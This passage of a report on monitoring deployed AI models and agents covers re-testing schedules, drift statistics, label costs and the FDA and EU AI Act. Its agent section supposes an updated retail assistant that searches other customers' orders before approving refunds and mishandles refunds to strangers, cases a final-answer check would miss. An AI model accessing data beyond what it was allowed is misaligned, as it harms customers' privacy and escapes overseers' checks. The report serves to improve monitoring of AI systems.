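Anthropic had benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but neither caught the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the benchmark scores barely moved. One of the bugs initially sent only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Out of 500 probes, about four would have gone to those servers, and even if all four had failed, the score would have dropped by less than one percentage point. Once a wrong server had handled a request, it would probably handle the follow-ups too, so a monitoring agent that sent all its probes in one session could easily have missed the bug. It would do better to spread them over many sessions and several hours.

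The results also depended on where the customer bought access. The misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but only 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock. In response, Anthropic decided to run its quality evaluations continuously on the production systems.

The retailer should therefore test with the same harness and hosting service that its customers' requests use. The refund tool is an exception, because a full test would pay out real money. The retailer can set up test orders where the tool does everything except transfer the money. Only real refunds will test that last step, which is one more reason to try the new version on a small share of customers first.

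## When to re-profile

Full re-profiling takes money and staff time, so the retailer can't do it every day. A monitoring agent can start a run on a set date, after a known update, or when an alarm goes off. The delay between the change and the test depends on the trigger.

### How long a change waits for a test

Suppose the agent tests the assistant every T days and a silent update arrives at a random moment. The next test comes T/2 days later on average and T days later at worst. If the agent tests every 91 days, the average delay is about 45 days.

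This assumes that the first check catches the change. If each check catches it with probability p, the agent will on average run (1 − p)/p unsuccessful checks first:

average delay = T/2 + T · (1 − p)/p

If checks are quarterly and each has an 80% chance of catching a change, the change goes undetected for about 68 days on average. With a 50% chance, the average is more than four months. These averages assume that checks miss changes only by chance. If no probe tests the faulty behaviour, the next check will miss it too.

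Quarterly checks can also miss short faults. The three Claude Code changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, so a check every 91 days would have had about a 37%, 16% and 4% chance, respectively, of falling within them. Quarterly checks can miss whole model versions too, since the model behind a name such as "deepseek-chat" has changed about every two months.

A known update can trigger a test without delay if the retailer controls the switch and tests first. Anthropic does something similar when it runs Petri on each new Claude model. If the provider makes the switch and announces it, the delay is the time it takes to notice the announcement and run the tests. But silent updates and changes in what customers ask never trigger a test.

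When an alarm triggers re-profiling, the delay depends on how fast evidence arrives. A detector that compares 24 hourly readings with the next 24 can respond in about a day, while one at a small hospital may need months to collect enough patients to fill one window. Detectors can also raise false alarms or miss real changes.

| Trigger | Delay after an announced update | Delay after a silent update |
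|---|---|---|
| Calendar, every 91 days | About 45 days on average | About 45 days on average |
| Known update | None if the company tests before it switches | Unlimited |
| Alarm | Hours to months, if the detector responds | Hours to months, if the detector responds |

A company should probably use all three, with the calendar as a backstop because it triggers a run even if nobody has noticed anything. At each scheduled run, somebody should also check that the answer key is current. If the returns policy has changed and the probes still expect the old answer, an assistant that gives customers the old answer will pass.

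### Profiles that expire

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft for banks, a profile lapses at the end of its validity interval or at the first change on its invalidation list, whichever comes sooner. One worked example is a coding agent that may propose changes to internal software but can't merge them. Its profile lasts one month, or until a material change to the model, the tools or the controls around the agent. With monthly tests, an unannounced update would go untested for about 15 days on average.

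In another example, a bank uses an agent to sort out payment exceptions. The vendor ships a new model version, which is a change on the invalidation list. The bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day. Under the draft, the committee has to decide what the agent may do while the profile is suspended. Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule would suspend the agent as well.

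The draft also calls for distinguishing changes that void a profile, changes that need a partial retest and changes that don't matter. It leaves open how to sort changes into these groups, which is the hardest part. Narrow tests missed the harm done by Anthropic's one-line cap on the length of Claude Code's replies, a change that would have looked like a good candidate for a partial retest.

A profile can lapse without any change to the software. In some of the draft's profiles, a person is supposed to approve every material action. If the logs show staff approving everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous under the draft, whatever its settings. If the retailer's staff began spending less time on each refund approval, that would be a reason to re-profile the agent, even if its model, prompt and tools hadn't changed.

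A bank can renew a profile without testing the agent. At the draft's lowest level of assurance, the bank compiles the profile from documents and settings, and a named owner signs it without anyone running the agent. One option in the draft is to revoke every profile after a fixed number of days unless the bank has "re-asserted or re-validated" it. Re-asserting a profile would restart that period but couldn't reveal a silent update, so the time limit protects the bank only if renewal requires new measurements.

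The one-month interval is only an example, and little research exists to support a better number. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems. It assigns 105 to behavioural evaluation and only 14 to temporal validity, which covers drift and evidence going out of date.

### Testing only the old failures

If full runs are expensive, the agent can retest part of the profile after most updates and leave the full run for later. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, measured what one such shortcut saves and what it misses. Their system, PerfOrch, sends each programming task to the model with the best record on that kind of task, so it needs a profile of every model, and providers keep releasing new versions.

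The October 2026 version of the PerfOrch paper proposes full profiling once a year. When a provider updates a model between full runs, PerfOrch tests the new version only on the problems the old version failed. This assumes the new version can still solve everything the old one solved.

The researchers tried this on five updates, using 820 problems (164 in each of five programming languages). They also ran each new version on the full set to see how far off the estimates were. The last column is calculated from the paper's percentages and does not appear in the paper itself.

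| Update | Old score | Estimated new score | Measured new score | Old successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.6-Luna | 78.66% | 96.46% | 93.78% | 22 of 645 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B to Qwen3.5-27B | 86.46% | 93.90% | 89.39% | 37 of 709 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash | 86.10% | 97.68% | 95.85% | 15 of 706 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.07% | 97.20% | 95.37% | 15 of 714 |
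| Grok 3 to Grok 4.1 | 88.41% | 97.68% | 95.98% | 14 of 725 |

The shortcut used 157,796 output tokens instead of 937,774, or 83% fewer. But it overstated every score by 1.70 to 4.51 percentage points because it did not check for regressions. For Qwen, it showed a gain of 7.4 points when the real gain was 2.9.

This shortcut may be acceptable for PerfOrch, which has to pick the best model. The estimates put the five models in the right order, except that Gemini and Grok tied. But the shortcut works badly for a monitoring agent, because the estimate can never be lower than the old score and so can't show that an update made a model worse. Yet on a different benchmark, a coding pipeline built on Qwen fell from 60.26% to 58.42% after the same update.

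The shortcut would also have missed the retailer's worst problem, which was that the new version mishandled attempts to refund somebody else's order. The old version had made no mistakes in that category, so the agent would have skipped it and reused the old perfect score.

### Adding a sample of old successes

Chen and colleagues rely on the annual run to catch regressions, so one could go undetected for a year. Retesting a random sample of the old successes after every update could catch regressions sooner, with less work than a full run each time. The calculations below use the paper's figures but don't appear in it.

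The Qwen estimate was 4.51 points too high, and 4.51% of 820 is about 37 problems. The old version had solved 709, so the new one had lost about 5% of them. If N is the number of old successes, R the number lost and n the size of the sample, then

Pr(sample contains at least one regression) ≈ 1 − (1 − R/N)ⁿ

With N = 709, R = 37 and n = 60, the probability is about 96%. The extra 60 problems would take about 11,700 tokens, raising the Qwen update from 18% to about 25% of the tokens used in a full run.

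A sample of 60 is less likely to catch a regression when regressions are rarer. For Grok, which lost 14 of 725 old successes, it would catch at least one only about 70% of the time. The agent would need to retest roughly 140 old successes to raise that to 95%.

The sample can also correct the estimated score. Suppose three of the 60 retested problems fail, which is 5%. The agent would then assume that the new Qwen had lost 5% of all 709 old successes. It solved 61 of the old failures, so the corrected score is

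(709 × 0.95 + 61) / 820 ≈ 89.6%

This is close to the measured 89.39%, though partly by luck. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so a sample of 60 is better for deciding whether to run the full set than for replacing it.

An assistant whose answers vary needs a more careful rule. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which limits random variation. If an unchanged assistant fails 2% of the probes it previously passed on any rerun, a sample of 60 will contain at least one failure about 70% of the time. The agent should therefore repeat the failed probes and compare the number of failures with the rate expected without an update before it orders a full run. It should also retest every previously passed probe in a dangerous category, such as refunds to strangers, and sample only the rest.

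### A schedule based on cost and risk

How often to test depends on what a run costs and how much harm a fault does before a test finds it. Let c be the cost of one run, u the number of harmful silent updates per year, h the harm per day from an undetected fault, and T the number of days between runs. The yearly cost is

365c/T + u · h · T/2

The first term is the cost of testing. The second is the harm done during the average wait of T/2 days. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

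T = √(730c / (u · h))

The retailer can apply this formula separately to each group of tests. The figures here are invented.

| Tests | Cost per run | Harmful silent updates per year | Harm per day | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to refund somebody else's order | $40 | 0.5 | $2,000 | 5 days |
| Product questions | $60 | 0.5 | $20 | 66 days |
| Tone of replies, which staff have to read | $300 | 1 | $5 | 209 days |

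If the whole profile had a single re-test date, the monitoring agent would test the refunds too rarely or the tone too often. The hardest value to estimate is u. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, but nobody knows how many of those did harm.

Rough guesses are good enough. If the harm per day is four times the retailer's guess, the best interval between tests shrinks only by half. Testing twice or half as often as is ideal raises the yearly cost by just 25%. But a weak test needs to run more often. If each run has only a 50% chance of catching a harmful change, the best schedule has about 1.7 times as many runs.

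The formula minimises average cost, but if a single fault could be ruinous, the company should instead set a limit on the loss it can accept from one fault and divide it by h to get the maximum time between tests. A retailer that could bear a loss of $5,000 would have to run the refund tests every two and a half days instead of every five. The same approach suits harms that money can't undo, such as a wrong prediction about a cancer patient.

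For an announced update, the question is which tests can wait until their next scheduled date. Let q be the probability that the update has damaged the behaviour, and w the number of days until that date. The agent should run the tests now if

q · h · w > c

With q at 10% and two days to go, running the refund tests now costs $40, while waiting has an expected cost of $400. With 100 days to go, checking the tone now costs $300, while waiting has an expected cost of $50. The agent should therefore run the refund tests now and check the tone later.

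Adding a change detector can make scheduled testing cheaper. On the figures in the table, testing refunds by calendar alone costs about $5,400 a year, including the harm from undetected faults. Suppose a detector catches three-quarters of the harmful silent updates within a day. Scheduled tests then need to catch only a quarter as many, so the best interval between them doubles and their cost, including harm, falls to $2,700. The one-day delay on the updates the detector catches adds about $750. The remaining saving of $1,950 would pay for 48 test runs triggered by false alarms. An hourly check at the usual 5% significance level would raise far more false alarms than that and cost more than it saved.

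### What the FDA expects

Regulators mostly expect new testing when a system changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices plan updates in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the final guidance on these plans. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists what a plan should contain. The examples below come from an imagined plan for the model that predicts how breast tumours respond to chemotherapy.

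- A description of the planned modifications, such as retraining the model on images from a new scanner.
- The method for developing, validating and implementing them, which might name the test patients and the accuracy the new version must reach.
- An assessment of their impact, including whether the retrained model could get worse on images from older scanners.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one. Other changes may still need an application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The manufacturer has to choose the tests and pass marks before it sees the new version, which makes a bad result harder to excuse. But a plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresees, so it probably wouldn't cover a silent update to a model rented from another company.

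The FDA's guidance is not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft, according to Mirto and colleagues. US banks have even less guidance, because in April 2026 the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk. That omission partly prompted the draft on agent reliability profiles.

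### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties in this area apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes, such as credit scoring. A shop's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

*Article 72* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up a monitoring system that actively collects and analyses data about it after launch. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act adds that monitoring should, where relevant, cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Act doesn't set an interval between tests, so the provider has to justify its own schedule.

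According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Its *Recital 128* page explains that a modification is substantial if it may affect the system's compliance, as a new software architecture might, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. As with the banks' invalidation lists, the provider may need to run tests to find out whether an update is substantial.

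As an exception, changes to a system that continues to learn after launch don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This exception resembles the FDA's approach but is narrower. A provider that replaces one finished model with another may not be able to use the exception.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, changed the dates.

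| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| December 2, 2027 | The main high-risk rules start for sensitive uses such as credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | The same rules start for AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if they were already in use |

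The earlier text, shown in the European Union's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2, 2026. Providers may now have to write their first plans without one.

The start date of the monitoring duty itself is less clear. The amendments postpone only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 72 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* interprets the duty as having applied since August 2, 2026 to providers of AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. However, the postponed sections contain the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has no duty until those rules apply.

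Updates also affect which older systems the Act covers. A high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant start date is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2030. A bank could therefore keep using a credit-scoring model from 2026 without following these rules, but they would apply if it significantly redesigned the model in 2028. This gives the bank a reason to avoid large updates, including some that would improve the model.

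The Act could eventually help companies that build high-risk systems on rented models. It requires such a company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The Act doesn't mention notice of updates, but a company could reasonably insist on it, since it can't judge whether a modification is substantial if it hasn't been told about it. The requirement for a written agreement is in one of the postponed sections, so it starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

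## What drift detection on live data can and cannot show

Between scheduled tests, a monitoring agent depends on alarms from live data. Most of these come from a two-sample test, which checks whether recent data could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the reference data. On unlabelled data, this test can't show whether the retailer's assistant still gives correct answers, which is what the retailer mainly wants to know.

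### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single number, such as the length of customers' messages or the probabilities that the hospital model predicts. For each sample, the agent calculates F(x), the share of cases at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

KS = maxₓ |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Suppose 40% of the hospital model's old predictions were 0.3 or lower, and 55% of its new ones are. The gap at 0.3 is 0.15. If the gap is smaller everywhere else, KS is 0.15.

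With n cases in one sample and m in the other, chance alone pushes KS above this value about 5% of the time:

1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m)

| Cases in each sample | Gap that raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |

A gap of 0.15 therefore raises no alarm with 100 cases in each sample but easily does with 1,000.

Whether a drift test raises an alarm depends on the sample size as well as the size of the change. If the retailer compares 10,000 messages from this month with 10,000 from last month, it will get an alarm even for a trivial change, such as the share of messages under 20 words moving from 50% to 52%. With small samples, a serious change can go undetected. The smallest hospital in Rafael-Palou and colleagues' simulation had 11 reference cases. With 20 new patients, the gap would have to reach about 0.51 to trigger an alarm, so the share of low predictions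 could rise from 20% to 70% without one. The formula is only rough for samples this small.

Faults that affect few cases are also hard to detect. If a fault changes only 5% of the messages, it can't move the underlying curve by more than 0.05, however badly it garbles them. Each sample would need about 1,500 cases for a gap of that size to reach the threshold.

An engineer can avoid trivial alarms by setting a minimum size of change. Leest and colleagues give the example of a rule that raises an alarm if the fraction of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. But a fixed cut-off that ignores the sample size has the opposite weakness, as Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, found with the population stability index (PSI). This measure, common in credit scoring, sorts values into bins and compares the new share in each bin, pᵢ, with the old share, qᵢ:

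PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Singh calculated PSI with ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2 on daily batches of census records drawn from a dataset that never changed. With 50 records a day, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days, compared with about 12 days at 150 records and fewer than one at 250. A batch of 50 puts only about five records in each bin, so each bin's share varies widely by chance from day to day.

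### The cost of repeated testing

A monitoring agent rarely runs one test. If it runs 50 independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 50 tests has a threshold of 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even if the tests are correlated, but it makes each test less sensitive. The multiplier in the KS formula rises from 1.36 to about 1.95, so with 100 cases in each sample, the gap needed for an alarm grows from 0.19 to 0.28. Bringing it back to 0.19 takes about twice as many cases. A milder correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised, which suits an agent that gives a person a list to check.

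Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results list identical counts with and without it. The KS test also raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30, although even a single test at the 5% level should average 1.5 such days. The experiment is therefore better evidence about PSI than about corrections for multiple testing.

Bonferroni also requires the engineer to know the number of tests in advance, which is impossible for a monitor that runs indefinitely. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test will eventually raise a false alarm if the agent keeps repeating it, even on a perfectly stable model.

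Sequential tests solve this problem, and the easiest way to understand them is as a bet. Suppose the retailer tolerates an error rate of 10%, and staff check a stream of randomly chosen answers. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the error rate has risen to 15%. Each wrong answer multiplies her money by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.944. If the error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

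0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 ≈ 1

so the game is fair. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long she plays. The agent can therefore check her balance after every answer, raise an alarm at $20, and keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for all time. If the error rate really is 15% from the start, she gets there after roughly 250 answers on average.

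The bettor takes longer to detect drift if the system has worked well for months first, because by then she has lost most of her money. Practical versions therefore spread the stake over many possible start dates. Farran's PITMonitor applies the same principle to models that predict probabilities, by checking where outcomes fall within the predicted distributions. On a standard benchmark, it detected drift about as often as the best alternatives, but it took much longer when the drift was local.

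### Two worlds that look the same

Better statistics can't remove the main limitation of unlabelled data. In two hypothetical worlds, the retailer receives the same 1,000 messages and the assistant gives the same answers. In 100 of the messages, customers ask to return something they bought 15 to 30 days ago, and the assistant says they can. It answers 850 of the other 900 messages correctly.

| | World A | World B |
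|---|---|---|
| Return window | 30 days | 14 days, but nobody told the assistant |
| Correct answers about these returns | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Other correct answers | 850 of 900 | 850 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% |

The monitoring agent bases its alarm on the messages and answers, which are identical in both worlds, so it raises the alarm equally often in each. If it raises a false alarm 5% of the time in World A, it will detect the fault in World B exactly 5% of the time. This holds whichever statistic the agent uses and however many messages it collects. It also holds for an agent that reads the logs with a language model, unless that agent can also read something that differs between the worlds, such as the current returns policy or customers' complaints.

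In the notation used earlier, where Q(a | x) is the probability that the system gives answer a to input x,

accuracy = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ Q(a | x) · P(Y = a | x)

Unlabelled data can show the distribution of inputs, P(x), and how the system responds to them, Q(a | x), but not which answers are correct. If the correct answer to every yes-or-no question were reversed, a system's accuracy could fall from 95% to 5% with no change in the data the monitoring agent records.

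Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that perfect knowledge of the old inputs and answers, and of the new inputs, is enough to calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if further assumptions determine P(Y | X) uniquely.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

One common assumption, covariate shift, is that each input still has the same correct answer and only the mix of inputs has changed. The agent can then estimate the new overall error rate by weighting the old error rate for each kind of question by its new share of the traffic. That is how the retailer could calculate that its error rate would rise from 3.6% to 5.2% when refund questions doubled. The estimate is wrong if the returns policy changes, and the agent can't make one for a new kind of question, which has no old error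 rate.

A different assumption, label shift, is that some correct answers become more or less common, but the cases that belong to each answer look the same as before. This might hold when a disease becomes more common but looks the same in patients.

The agent has to choose between these assumptions, and the data may not show which is correct. Suppose a model flags X-rays for pneumonia, and half the patients have it. The model flags 90% of the X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 30% of the rest, so it flags 60% overall and is right 80% of the time. One winter, it flags 75% of the X-rays.

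- If a flagged X-ray is still as likely as before to show pneumonia (75%), and an unflagged one as likely to be clear (87.5%), accuracy has fallen to about 78%.
- If the model still flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without, then 75% of patients must now have pneumonia, and accuracy has risen to 85%.

The same observation can therefore mean that the model has got worse or better. Garg and colleagues give a more general version of this example and conclude that no single method can be right under both assumptions.

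Average thresholded confidence assumes that the relation between a model's confidence and its accuracy stays stable. If the model is right on 90% of a labelled sample, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 84% of new cases exceed that level, it estimates that accuracy is now 84%. On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, these estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When the test photographs showed subtypes absent from the training data, the average error was 7 to 18 points across four datasets, compared with 4 to 10 for familiar subtypes. With errors that large, a company can't rely on the method to detect a five-point fall in accuracy.

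Agreement between several models can also be used to estimate their accuracy without labels. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 82% of the time, a is either 90% or 10%. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) notes this ambiguity and resolves it with a further assumption, such as that most of the models do better than chance. The independence assumption is often less plausible, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

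*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to predict the first one's errors and tests whether harmful errors have increased. Harmful errors are the right thing to test for, but the second model must still predict errors accurately after the shift. It would predict the same errors in both of the worlds described above.

### Do drift alarms track loss of performance?

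In *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020), Arnold, Boston and colleagues at IBM warned that changes in the inputs are fairly easy to detect but can produce many false positives, because inputs can change without accuracy falling. They proposed monitoring predicted accuracy and business results instead. Later experiments have measured the size of the problem.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real change, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020, and a classifier that looks for 14 findings. Every 30 days, they compared a sample of 500 recent images with an earlier sample. Their test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares many measurements at once, here a compressed version of each image and the classifier's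 outputs. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, but the classifier's average AUC, which measures how well it separates patients with a finding from those without, barely changed.

The alarm correctly detected a change in the X-rays, but it would have been a mistake to take it as a sign of worse performance. The stable AUC isn't proof that the classifier was safe either, because COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings and software had extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports. Averages can also hide problems with particular findings. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, but the scores for some individual findings moved more.

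Sample size mattered here too. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of male patients, samples of 500 chest X-rays never came close to triggering an alarm. Samples of 4,000 triggered one after a 40% increase, but some hospitals take months to produce that many.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) compared two drift monitors for chest X-ray classifiers. One tested the model's internal representation of each image, and the other tested the model's outputs for five conditions. The researchers altered images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran both monitors on two models. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and the output monitor in 52%.

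They then made changes that couldn't do any harm through the model's outputs. The last layer of each classifier turns the representation h, a list of 1,024 numbers, into 18 outputs:

z = Wh + b

Because W has many more inputs than outputs, h can move in many directions δ for which Wδ = 0. These moves don't change the outputs, since W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind. The representation monitor raised an alarm for all six, and the output monitor for none.

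They also tried to predict how much each altered condition would harm the model. Their main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Guessing the average harm gave a typical error of 0.0148, and a prediction based on the shift in output probabilities reduced this to 0.0068. Predictions from the representation did no better than guessing. But when harm was measured as loss of AUC, the representation gave the best predictions and the output probabilities did worse than guessing. A company therefore has to decide which kind of failure it cares about before it chooses a monitor.

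Both main models had an average AUC below 0.75, the quality standard Badea and colleagues had set in advance. Two further models that scored above 0.75 gave the same result on harmless changes, so weak models probably don't explain that result.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison of 15 existing monitors and a new one, CALD, on 14 datasets, including medical records, bank customers and photographs. The researchers set every monitor to raise false alarms 5% of the time on unshifted data. In seven datasets, the shift reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which they counted as harmful. In the other seven, accuracy fell by less or rose. CALD briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict its own predictions on the new data while staying correct on a few old labelled cases. If the model can do both easily, the new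 data probably differ from the old, and CALD raises an alarm.

The table averages the paper's results over the seven datasets in each group. A monitor that always raised an alarm would score 0% and 100%.

| Monitor | Stayed silent on harmless shifts | Raised an alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 17% | 94% |
| Entropy (how undecided the model is) | 42% | 96% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance (how unusual the input is) | 61% | 65% |
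| CALD with the model TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| CALD with the model TabICL | 57% | 95% |

MMD detected nearly all the harmful shifts, but mostly because it raised an alarm at almost everything. On one census dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 existing monitors raised an alarm every time. CALD did best with TabICL, but with TabPFN it missed many harmful shifts that the much simpler entropy monitor caught. Nguyen and colleagues tuned CALD's learning rate using data they knew had shifted, which a company wouldn't have, though they report similar average results with a fixed rate.

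They also explain why no monitor of this kind can be perfect. Let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. If the correct answers stay the same, then

change in error rate = P_new(M) − P_old(M)

A shift in live data affects accuracy only if it changes the proportion of inputs the model gets wrong. A monitor that responds to every shift will raise alarms about harmless ones, and without labels it cannot identify which inputs the model gets wrong.

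### What labels cost

To find out whether accuracy has fallen, the retailer has to check some answers. Suppose accuracy used to be p₀, and the retailer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to p₁, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of cases it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a fall from 90% to 85%, this gives [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 250.

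| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labelled cases | Staff time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 2 hours |
| 85% | 250 | 8 hours |
| 88% | 1,470 | 49 hours |
| 89% | 5,730 | 191 hours |

Detecting a five-point fall takes only a day's work, but detecting a one-point fall takes more work than most companies can do. The calculation also assumes that the old accuracy is known. If the retailer has to estimate both the old and new accuracy from samples of equal size, it needs about 540 cases from each period. The 250 cases also cover only the overall average. If refund questions make up a fifth of the messages, a random sample of 250 contains only about 50 of them, so the retailer should sample refund questions separately.

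The labelled sample has to reflect current traffic. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that labels 90 men and 10 women every month because that used to be its mix of patients. If its model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, the sample will show an accuracy of about 91%. If the mix of patients reverses, true accuracy falls to about 81%, but the sample still shows 91%. Drift detection can warn the hospital that its sample is out of date.

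If staff label a few cases every week, a sequential test lets the agent check the results as they arrive. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) provides one that also works when labels arrive late. Its null hypothesis is that performance hasn't become unacceptably worse, rather than that nothing has changed, so a harmless shift shouldn't trigger the test. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) frames the problem the same way.

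Drift alarms can help decide when to label more. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* recommends that a system alert people instead of retraining if it has detected drift but has too few labels, or if accuracy has held up. The alert also makes the system more sensitive for a while, and the system can still retrain later if enough labels arrive. This is more useful than an alarm with no response plan, which *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) finds is missing from several recent detection methods. But the retailer shouldn't wait for an alarm before labelling, because a change like the one in World B would never trigger one.

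### Why agents are harder to monitor

The experiments above all tested classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. An agent built on a language model writes free text, so the monitoring agent first has to turn each reply into numbers, and its choice of numbers determines what it can detect. If it uses length or embeddings, it could miss a change from "You have 30 days to return it" to "You have 14 days to return it", because the two replies are equally long and probably have similar embeddings. Tracking length could also raise a false alarm when an update makes replies longer but leaves refund decisions the same.

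Labels also take more time. If a person needs 15 minutes to read a conversation, look up the policy and check the tool calls, 250 cases take more than 60 hours. A judge model is faster, but its mistakes make a change in the error rate harder to detect. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 5% of right ones. When the true error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the share of answers the judge rejects rises only from 12.5% to about 16.3%, and the retailer needs about 520 cases instead of 250. The judge's error rates also have to stay the same after the update, which the retailer can confirm only with human labels.

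Messages in the same conversation are also correlated, as reworded probes are. With five messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.5 between them, 10,000 messages carry about as much information as 3,300 independent ones. The agent also influences its own inputs. If a new version gives vaguer replies, customers will ask more follow-up questions, and a monitor may report data drift when the model caused the change.

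Finally, an agent's behaviour can change while its answers stay the same. Naveed and colleagues point out that checking only the final response can miss loops, unnecessary tool calls and even an unsafe action that led to the right answer. After an update, the retailer's assistant might start searching other customers' orders before it approves a refund. The customer would get the same reply and refund, so a test of final answers would show no drift, and a person who checked only the refund would mark it correct.

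To catch this, the monitoring agent has to record each step and compare which tools the assistant calls, in what order and with what arguments. This brings back the problem of repeated testing, since five measurements on each of ten tools make 50 tests. It also raises more alarms about harmless changes, because a new version may reach the same answer by a different but equally good route. Monitoring the assistant's written reasoning has the same drawback. For the most dangerous actions, a fixed rule is more dependable than a drift test. The retailer can block any search for an order that doesn't belong to the customer in the conversation.

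## What simulated drift can and cannot show

An engineer can count the changes a drift monitor misses only if she knows when they happened. Live data rarely include this information, so she simulates drift. She takes data from a stable period, makes a change at a known point and checks whether the monitor raises an alarm. Research on drift detectors relies almost entirely on synthetic data for this reason, according to *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026).

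### How to inject drift

An engineer can alter the inputs, the outputs or the model, or replay a change that really happened.

| What changes | How the retailer could do it | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Double the share of refund questions in a set of recorded messages | How customers would react to the assistant's replies |
| Outputs | Replace "30 days" with "14 days" in some recorded answers | The cause of the fault and its other effects |
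| Model | Send the probes to a slightly damaged model, as the TinyChange benchmark does | Faults in the harness or the documents |
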